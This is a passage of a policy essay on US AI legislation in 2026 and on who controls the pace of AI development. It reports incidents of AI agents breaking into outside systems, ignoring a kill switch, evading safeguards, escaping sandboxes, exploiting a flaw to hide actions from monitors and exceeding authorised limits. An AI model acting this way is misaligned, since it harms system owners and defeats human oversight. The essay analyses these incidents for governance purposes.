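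Rules differ in what a government must know to write them, to verify that companies comply, and to notice when the rules fail. To set a speed limit, a legislature needs a rough idea of how speed affects deaths. Police need a radar gun to enforce it, and accident statistics show whether it works. For AI rules, one of these tasks is often easy and another hard.

| Rule | To write it | To verify compliance | To notice that it has failed |
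| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers must prove safety | That a serious danger is possible, and who should judge the proof | How to tell good evidence of safety from bad | What approved models turn out to do |
| Liability for harm | Which harms developers should pay for | Whether the model caused the harm and, under some versions, what a careful developer would have done | Which harms nobody sued over |
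| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Which events matter | What happened inside the company | How many incidents went unreported |
| Independent audits | What auditors should check, and who may be one | Whether the developer followed its safety plan or, in stricter versions, whether the plan is good enough | Whether auditors miss or hide problems |
| Ability to shut a model down | Which systems to cover, and how fast they must stop | The result of a realistic drill | Whether the model can resist, or has copies elsewhere |
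| Compute threshold | Roughly how much computing power a dangerous model needs | How many chips the developer used, and for how long | What models below the threshold can do |
| Default after a missed deadline | What should happen if the agency does nothing | Whether the agency has acted by the date | Whether the agency's rule is any good |

Several states have enacted rules of these kinds. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes laws in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, though Connecticut's mainly protects whistleblowers. Federal rules are still only proposals, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027.

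| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| California's SB 813 | Signed in 2026 | A framework for independent organisations that assess AI models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours |
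| Illinois' SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Safety plans, incident reports, annual independent audits |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government testing and standards, incident reports, liability |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Introduced in July, and Trahan is revising it | Audits, licensed verifiers, incident reports |
| Off-switch proposal (Lieu and Moran) | Apparently the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July | A working way to shut down the most powerful models |
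| Senator Mark Kelly's framework | A plan for legislation | Hazard levels and safeguards, which agencies must publish within six months |
| S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 (Sanders and Casar) | In committee | A pause on the largest models and a ban on superintelligence |

### Proof of safety

If a company must prove that its product is safe, unclear evidence counts against the company. Before 1962, an American company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected, so unclear evidence favoured the company. Since then, companies have had to wait for FDA approval.

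The thalidomide case shows how much the person reviewing a company's evidence has to know. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who received the application in 1960, did not know that the drug caused birth defects. But she was a doctor and pharmacologist, and she could see that the company's evidence was thin. She kept asking for more, and each new submission restarted the 60-day review period, until news of the birth defects arrived from Europe. A reviewer without her training might well have allowed the drug onto the market.

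Several proposals would treat AI models similarly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, even internal, and would require the models to meet the government's safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for each advanced model before release. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants high-risk systems to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

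A member of Congress could vote for any of these rules without knowing what a model can do, but the evaluators would have to know. Suppose an agency must rule on 100 models, ten of them dangerous. Skilled reviewers reject nine of the ten dangerous models and, by mistake, nine of the 90 safe ones. They approve 82 models, of which one, or about 1.2%, is dangerous. Reviewers who cannot interpret the evidence might reject half of each group. They approve 50 models, of which five, or 10%, are dangerous, the same share as before the review. The public faces fewer dangerous models only because fewer models are approved, and rejecting half of them at random would give the same result on average.

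Interpreting the evidence is hard because serious failures may be rare. A model that fails once in every 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So if a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If people use the model a hundred million times a day, there could still be up to 100,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A reviewer has to judge whether they do, and whether the model detected that it was being tested.

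Reviewers may not yet have the tools to judge whether a system is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. If that is right, a strict duty to prove safety would in practice be a pause until the science improves, and a lenient one would be a formality. Lawmakers should know which of these they are voting for, though either might be defensible.

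### Liability for harm

In a 1984 article comparing liability with safety regulation, the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability has the advantage when companies understand the risks of their activities better than the government does. A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes will use its own knowledge to avoid causing it, so the government does not need that knowledge. This argument fits AI well, but Shavell also argued that liability works badly when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do or might never be sued.

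A $50 million precaution that reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a thousand is worth $1 billion to society. But a developer worth $20 billion can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves the developer only $20 million on average, and it has no financial reason to spend the $50 million. Kornbluh puts Anthropic's valuation at its stock-market launch at $1.5 trillion. A company of that size could lose the full $1 trillion, so the same precaution would save it $1 billion on average. Liability may therefore restrain the largest developers better than the smaller ones trying to catch up with them.

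Lawsuits also depend on somebody noticing the harm. Australia did not know for 84 days that an OpenAI model had broken into its Medicare portal.

The kind of liability determines how much a court must know about a model's capabilities. Under *strict liability*, a developer pays if its model caused the harm, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the court has to decide what a reasonable developer would have foreseen and done. Accounts of the SAFE AI Act differ on this point. Kornbluh, writing before the sponsors published their draft text, describes liability for "reasonably foreseeable injuries". Hashim and colleagues, writing afterwards, describe liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties. If developers pay only for what they could have foreseen, judges and juries will have to decide what could have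 been known about a model's capabilities at its release, and both sides will hire experts to testify about it.

Lawmakers can make liability cases easier for courts to decide. Kornbluh suggests letting victims cite a broken safety rule as evidence of negligence. Senator Kelly would hold companies liable if they knowingly hid serious risks. A court could often tell from a company's own emails whether it had done so.

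### Incident reports and whistleblowers

It is hard to define which events a reporting law should cover. California's SB 53 did not cover the Medicare breach or the attack on Hugging Face because it counted loss of control only when it caused death or injury. A duty to report any time a model enters a computer system without permission would have covered both, and lawmakers would not have had to predict which systems models could enter.

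*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The report says California still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort incident reports. A broad definition of a serious incident could bring a small office more trivial reports than it can handle, and an important report may be hard to tell apart from the rest.

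A regulator can estimate how many incidents it is missing without knowing what the models can do. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. Similarly, suppose developers report 40 break-ins in a year and victims separately report 20, eight of which developers also reported. Developers therefore reported 40% of the break-ins that victims reported. If they reported the same share of all break-ins, there were about 100. The true number would probably be higher, because a break-in that leaves obvious traces is more likely to appear on both lists. Even so, the estimate would be enough to show the regulator that the reporting rule was failing.

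Whistleblowers provide another check, since they can reveal what a company did as well as what its models can do. SB 53's specific protections cover employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They leave out many others who might notice a problem, such as an engineer who sees a colleague switch off a safeguard. Utah's HB 286 would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The legislator who wrote the bill plans to reintroduce it.

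### Audits

Checking a developer's compliance with its own safety plan takes relatively little knowledge of AI compared with judging whether the plan is good enough. If a company has promised to test every model for hacking ability before staff use it, an auditor can compare the dates of the tests with the dates of first use. Tam describes the Illinois audits that start in 2028 as compliance audits.

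Judging whether a developer's safety plan is adequate requires much more knowledge of AI capabilities than checking compliance. The FRONTIER Act would require both, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary critical of the bill. Large developers would have a compliance audit every year. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also have to hire licensed organisations to judge whether their plans, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Congress would not have to decide how safe each plan is, but the licensed organisations would, and the Commerce Department would have to know which organisations deserved a licence. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for audits, told the Associated Press that models are getting harder to oversee as they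 become more powerful.

Auditors may also have reasons not to find problems. The Federation of American Scientists points out that AI developers currently choose the outside firms that assess them. It proposes a clearinghouse that would collect fees from the industry and assign the auditors.

There is good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen and paid makes their reports more honest. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. For half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Random assignment does not make an auditor competent,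 though, and the government of Gujarat already knew how to measure smoke, so it could catch a dishonest auditor by measuring again. Nobody can yet check a judgement about catastrophic AI risk by repeating a measurement.

### A working off switch

In July 2026, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems (Benedetto and Lewis, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, 2026). California may go further. In November, experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom proposed that developers should have verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

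A rule requiring a kill switch is easy to write because being able to stop a model is useful whatever the model can do. Inspectors could verify compliance by timing unannounced drills, but a drill shows only that the model stopped on that occasion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, an OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch and got past several other safeguards before people stopped it manually. To be confident that a switch will work, an inspector must therefore know something about whether the model can get around it. The developer also cannot switch off a stolen copy, or one whose weights it has published.

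Somebody must also decide when to use the switch. American stock exchanges have partly solved a similar problem with a rule, in force since 2013, that stops trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. Nobody has to work out why prices are falling first. A law could likewise require a developer to pause a model automatically when it contacts an outside server without permission. Some pauses would be false alarms, which would be a nuisance in a research laboratory and possibly dangerous in a hospital that relied on the model.

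### How a compute threshold goes wrong

A compute threshold triggers legal requirements when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both set that number at 10²⁶. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of one) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would reach about 10²⁶. Training it on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take roughly a month.

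A computing-power threshold is useful mainly because officials can check it from chip and electricity records without running the model. It also exempts companies whose models are far too small to matter. But computing power is an indirect measure of capability, and the relationship between the two keeps changing.

If a dangerous model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods divide the operations needed by *g* each year, the same capability will take 3 × 10²⁶/*g*ᵗ operations after *t* years. The number needed falls below a threshold *T* after log(3 × 10²⁶/*T*)/log *g* years. Barnett cites estimates of *g* between 3 and 60.

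| Threshold | Time until the model escapes it if *g* = 3 | If *g* = 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ operations | 12 months | 3 months |
| 10²⁵ operations | 37 months | 10 months |

Even at the slowest rate, a threshold of 10²⁶ that was exactly right when the legislature chose it would be wrong a year later. Developers would still file the same reports on their largest models, so an official who read only those reports would not notice the problem. Finding it would require testing models that the law does not cover.

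A lower threshold lasts longer but covers more harmless systems. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that the Sanders and Casar bills would pause systems trained on more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is working, and would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A company that retrained the same model during the pause would exceed the limit, even though millions of people used GPT-4 for years without a catastrophe.

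Barnett notes that a model can also become more capable without more training if its users let it run for longer on each problem, and a training threshold does not count those operations. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it some of the large model's abilities using much less computing power. Kornbluh says that Chinese laboratories have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models.

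Lawmakers can reduce this problem by revising the threshold. From January 2027, California's technology department must review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend changes. But the review requires someone at the department to know what smaller models can do.

Adding a financial test helps a little, though a test based on revenue alone would miss a well-funded start-up with no product to sell. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill avoids this by covering developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual research budget for AI exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

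Thresholds are safest when crossing them leads to a closer look rather than a ban. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit models above a threshold to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. One of the bill's stated purposes is to give Congress empirical data to base its decisions on. If the threshold is too low, the government wastes some time testing a harmless model. It would be sensible to also test a few models just below the threshold, since the rule will fail there first.

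### Deadlines with consequences

Legislators who lack technical knowledge often tell an agency to write the rules, and the agency then takes years. In 1984, Congress set a series of deadlines to hurry the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had been slow to carry out an earlier law on hazardous waste. If the agency missed a deadline to set treatment standards for certain wastes, companies could no longer bury those wastes untreated. After the last deadline, in May 1990, this ban covered all untreated hazardous waste that still had no standard.

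Members of Congress did not need to know how to treat cyanide to decide that a ban was better than letting companies bury it untreated. The ban also gave chemical companies, which might otherwise have preferred delay, a reason to want the EPA to finish its rules.

The severity of the default seems to have mattered. For some wastes, missing an earlier deadline in 1988 or 1989 led only to mild restrictions, and the agency left many of those wastes without standards. It issued the last set of standards in May 1990, when the full ban was about to apply. The agency had also had more time by then, so the approaching ban may be only part of the reason.

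Kornbluh wants Congress to use the same device for AI. Senator Kelly's plan would give technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish AI hazard levels, but agencies can easily miss a deadline that has no default attached. The Sanders and Casar bills come closer to the 1984 law, because their pause would last until a review process exists. A president who opposed AI regulation would then have a strong reason to create that process, but could make it very weak. A default can make an agency act but doesn't ensure that its rule is good, and officials in a hurry may copy whatever the industry gives them.

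Rules based on dates can also slow development directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use powerful new models to develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A regulator could enforce this by checking dates in the company's records, once it had decided which models counted as powerful. The SAFE AI Act would let the government's testing centre limit either the growth in models' capabilities or the inputs to developing them. A limit on inputs, such as the number of chips a company uses for research, would be much easier to check than one on capabilities, since even METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

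Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest fault.

### The costs of rules written in ignorance

A rule that doesn't depend on what AI systems can do may cover many harmless ones. Jayapal's framework would require every AI company to obtain a public charter, but it does not define "AI company", so nobody can tell how many businesses would need one. At a panel in December, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, warned that states might adopt different definitions of AI products. Keith reports that Schruers thinks such inconsistencies burden small businesses most. Schruers represents some of the world's largest companies, but he is probably right about this, because small firms have fewer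 lawyers.

Rules that apply to every firm can still entrench the large ones. Garrett Johnson and colleagues studied more than 27,000 websites after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising.

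Amuse on X fears something similar from the FRONTIER Act. If only a few organisations are licensed to verify models and each appointment takes months, the shortage could keep new developers out as effectively as a ban. The bill's tiers reduce this danger because only companies with billions in revenue have to hire a licensed verifier. The Government Accountability Office would also examine the market for verifiers every year. This would at least reveal a shortage, and the office needs no knowledge of AI to count verifiers.

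The most serious criticism is that lawmakers who don't understand AI let companies define the standard. SB 53 allows each developer to write its own safety plan, so a developer can comply by promising little. Supporters accept this as a first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Regulators and rivals can at least compare published plans. In September, however, a coalition of campaign groups told the Senate that the government, not AI companies, must set binding standards (letter published by ARI, 2026). Newsom's advisers have since recommended that California set baseline standards itself.

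Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster that involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion, and resulted from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge, and no other part of the government could suspend a model. An official who could not tell what a model was capable of would struggle to prove an imminent risk on that scale, which would favour the developer. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim argues that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than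 the FRONTIER Act.

Ignorance is also a reason not to settle on one rule too early. *Trust but Verify* treats California's law as an experiment the federal government can learn from. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. If Congress overrode state laws before anyone knew which of them worked, it would lose a fairly easy way to gather evidence.

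### What a poorly informed government can do

Rules requiring incident reports, compliance audits, shutdown drills and waiting periods reduce what a government has to know about AI capabilities. Officials can verify compliance largely from logs, dates and observed events, whatever the model can do. Strict liability also reduces what a government has to know when victims can detect the harm and developers can afford to pay for it.

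Duties to prove safety mostly shift the problem of understanding AI systems from lawmakers to reviewers. Negligence rules shift it to courts, and judgements about safety plans shift it to licensed verifiers. A statutory default shifts it to an agency and adds a date. This can be an improvement, because it is easier to find 50 good reviewers than to educate 535 members of Congress. But the reviewers have to exist, and lawmakers need some way to tell whether they are any good.

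A compute threshold requires little knowledge of capabilities at first, but more each year. Premise 1 comes closest to being right about the last column of the table of rules, because thresholds, off switches and proofs of safety can all fail unnoticed unless independent testers keep checking the models.

The rules that require the least knowledge also tend to steer AI the least. The government learns from an incident report that a model escaped, but the report may not change what the developer builds next. A pause on large training runs is an exception, because Congress would need to know very little to impose one and it would change a great deal, but it would stop useful models along with dangerous ones. Poor information therefore limits how precisely a government can steer AI more than how strongly. Premise 1 is false if steering means slowing AI development or making companies pay for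 the damage they do, but it is much closer to the truth if steering means stopping only the dangerous models.

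## Who controls how the AI transition unfolds

People who think democratic governments can't steer the AI transition disagree about who controls it. Some name the executives of AI companies, others name the companies' investors or rival states, and some think nobody is in control.

### A test for control

As defined at the start, a party controls a development to the extent that a different choice, with consequences the party could bear, would have changed it. Robert Dahl similarly wrote in a 1957 article that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The definition leaves out choices with unbearable consequences because almost anyone can change something by ruining themselves. For example, a chief executive could delete all her company's models, but her board would dismiss her and rivals would hire her staff.

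In May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an executive order on reviewing frontier models. A draft gave the government 90 days for each review. An adviser quoted by PPC Land (2026) says Trump held back after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised him on AI. The version Trump later signed allows 30 days. Sacks influenced the order, but Trump controlled it, because he could have signed the 90-day version anyway.

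An institution can also have formal authority without much control. A town council may have the legal right to refuse a data centre, but if the company builds it in the next county instead, the company still ends up with the same amount of computing power.

Acting first does not show that a company controls the transition, either. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Anthropic's promise may have led to OpenAI's, but OpenAI might have made it anyway. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing how to pace AI development for weeks.

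### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI paused its own work several times in 2026. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again on 20 September, this time for 11 days, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet.

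During its September pause in training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. If OpenAI had carried on training, those flaws would probably have stayed open for longer, and further break-ins would have been more likely. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the company now trains its frontier models without internet access and lets them practise on stored copies of web pages. No law required any of this. OpenAI's executives could have decided otherwise, so they have a lot of control over how safely the company works.

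They had much less effect on the pace of AI. If time horizons double every four months, 11 days of progress lengthens them by about 6%, and two weeks by about 8%. These figures overstate the effect, because OpenAI says the summer pause "did not halt all research". The company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

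In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI could have released the model and left its customers to bear some of the risk. Shelving a release mainly affects who can use a model, and does not by itself stop the developer from using it internally or training a successor.

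Executives also exercise control when they do nothing. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, the executives could have prevented some of those incidents, with less disruption than pausing afterwards.

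### How far one company can slow the frontier

Suppose three American companies lead AI development. Company A is two months ahead of B, five months ahead of C and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If A stops for a year and everyone else continues as before, the frontier is delayed by only two months, because B will reach each new capability two months later than A would have. In general, the delay is the length of the pause or the lead over the best developer still working, whichever is shorter.

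| Who pauses for a year | Delay to the frontier |
| --- | --- |
| Company A | 2 months |
| Companies A and B | 5 months |
| All American developers | 8 months |
| All American and Chinese developers | 12 months |

The leads in this example are invented, and real competitors would react. They might win A's customers and speed up, or slow down because they had been copying A's models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI, which paused over the summer, with Meta, which was doing the opposite.

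The example helps to explain a decision Anthropic made in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under its rewritten policy it no longer has to pause when it has no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could have kept the pledge. If it was behind at the time, pausing would not have slowed progress at the frontier, so the change is defensible if only pace matters. But a pause also prevents harm from the company's own models, whether or not it is ahead, and Anthropic's models have broken into other organisations' systems too. Keeping the pledge might also have made rivals more willing to make the same one.

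Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, the same problem described earlier for governments. Many of their staff agree that no company can slow frontier AI development alone. In late July, 1,134 employees of leading developers, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026), and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

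In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower AI progress and proposes three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, who could check whether it was keeping its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so a government that wants them to slow down may have to give them permission.

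An agreement between just two companies might still accomplish a lot. The writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, the third-place company is far behind both, and the two leaders could gain much more time together than either could alone.

Who has to take part in slowing AI development depends on how much time safety work needs. Amodei suggested in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that many years are necessary and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If Lifland is right, American companies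 could not gain enough time even if they all agreed to slow down.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is supposed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the whole system. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

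Any of the six companies could have refused to sign. Refusal by Anthropic or OpenAI would probably have changed little, because both had already promised to admit outside evaluators. The accord may have made more difference to Meta and xAI. But it names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a reluctant company could choose an undemanding auditor and still claim to comply.

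Trump had more room to choose differently. He could have asked Congress for a binding law or made government contracts depend on an audit. He was also unusually well placed to get an agreement on the pace of development, because every leading American developer was taking part and several of their chief executives publicly favoured slowing down, but he did not want one. Sacks said afterwards that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

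The agreement's effects may grow because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which governments might later put into law. If that happens, the companies that attend those meetings will have shaped the rules well before Congress debates them.

### Restrictions on data centres

In November American communities voted on about 45 data centre measures and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to Landes, who draws on tracking that Tom's Hardware cited. Crowell & Moring puts the number of restrictive measures passed at more than 40. The voters had real control over what happened near their homes. If they had voted the other way, some of those towns would have got a data centre, with its noise and demand for electricity.

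They had far less control over AI. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, and a company that one county turns away can usually build in another. Local refusals would slow AI development noticeably only if they became common enough to make suitable sites scarce. Most of the voters were mainly worried about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, and were not trying to slow AI development.

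A state can do more than a town because it can close many sites to data centres at once. Texas, which paused grid approvals for data centres in 2026, is especially well placed to do this because most of the state has its own electricity grid, largely outside federal regulation. If Texas had kept approving connections, AI companies could have expanded there sooner. But these companies can also build in other states or generate their own power, so even Texas probably affects where they build more than how fast their models improve.

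### Executives and their investors

The best evidence that executives control how the transition unfolds is how much they have changed voluntarily, from OpenAI's offline training to Anthropic's pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of its builders and the societies that govern it. He also believes a careful company can get its rivals to be more careful. He says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. This is at most influence, not control, and the evidence is his own recollection. He concedes that being ahead gives a company more of this influence but also accelerates the field.

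Others think money controls how the transition unfolds. According to Quartz, Amodei wrote in January that the "trap" was the trillions of dollars at stake. Basu reports that Anthropic, in the leaked prospectus for its stock-market launch, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This suggests he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder, though chief executives also have other reasons to put off answering to shareholders.

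Investors could stop frontier development by refusing to fund it, but they would have to act together, since others would replace any single investor who withdrew. They have no means of making such a decision collectively. They have also tolerated small delays. On 29 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused, reports said the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI had said its earlier security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but apparently it could bear them. Nobody knows whether investors would tolerate a year-long pause, because no leading company has tried one.

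### The powers states have and do not use

In *How the State Built This AI Moment*, a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm argue that governments helped the AI industry grow. They criticise what the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff calls the "law-lag narrative", in which technology moves first and law struggles to catch up. They point to the national AI strategies published since 2017, British tax breaks for AI companies, and a $140 million American programme to set up seven research institutes. They note that even the draft AI Act was meant to encourage people to embrace AI.

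The essay shows that governments helped AI develop, which is different from controlling it now. The government funding it describes is also small compared with what companies spend, and OpenAI and Google would very probably have built large language models without those seven institutes.

Better evidence that states have control came in summer 2026. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. The government did this without a general AI statute, and both companies complied.

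The same government declined to do more. When Trump cancelled the signing of his executive order in May, he said of America's lead over China, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" (Fortune (2026)). The order he later signed made the reviews voluntary. In September, Trump again refused to slow down, even though the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. A joint slowdown would need both governments, so either could prevent it by refusing to take part.

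A government that chooses not to act looks much like one that lacks the power to. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that people also exercise power by keeping an issue off the agenda. If Trump could have made the accord binding and chose not to, he controlled that outcome as much as if he had signed a law.

Officials do not always need to understand an industry to use their power over it. Rusbridger recalls that few MPs understood the financial derivatives behind the crash of 2008. The British government still took majority ownership of the Royal Bank of Scotland within months, but only after the damage was done.

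### Whether nobody is in control

*Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (Rhodes, 2026) describes a circle of excuses. AI companies say only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both say they cannot stop because of China. Rhodes, a former deputy national security adviser to President Obama, calls it a myth that nothing can be done.

Each excuse may be partly true, but together they are misleading. When the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws, no senator could have changed the result by voting differently, but the senators still controlled it together. Similarly, all the AI companies together could slow frontier development considerably, even though no single company can.

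Unlike senators, AI companies mostly have no procedure for reaching a joint decision. A group that cannot make or enforce an agreement may not have control in any useful sense, even if its members could change everything by acting together. This is why the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools, and why governments matter so much. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways for developers to stop when a model fails a safety test, ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty. A legal duty lets companies cooperate without having to trust each other, because each knows that the law binds the others.

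For the most part, nobody controls the global pace of AI, because no institution can bind both the United States and China. But the US federal government could slow American development.

People might still lose control gradually, without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Voters might keep all their formal rights but have less and less influence over what governments do.

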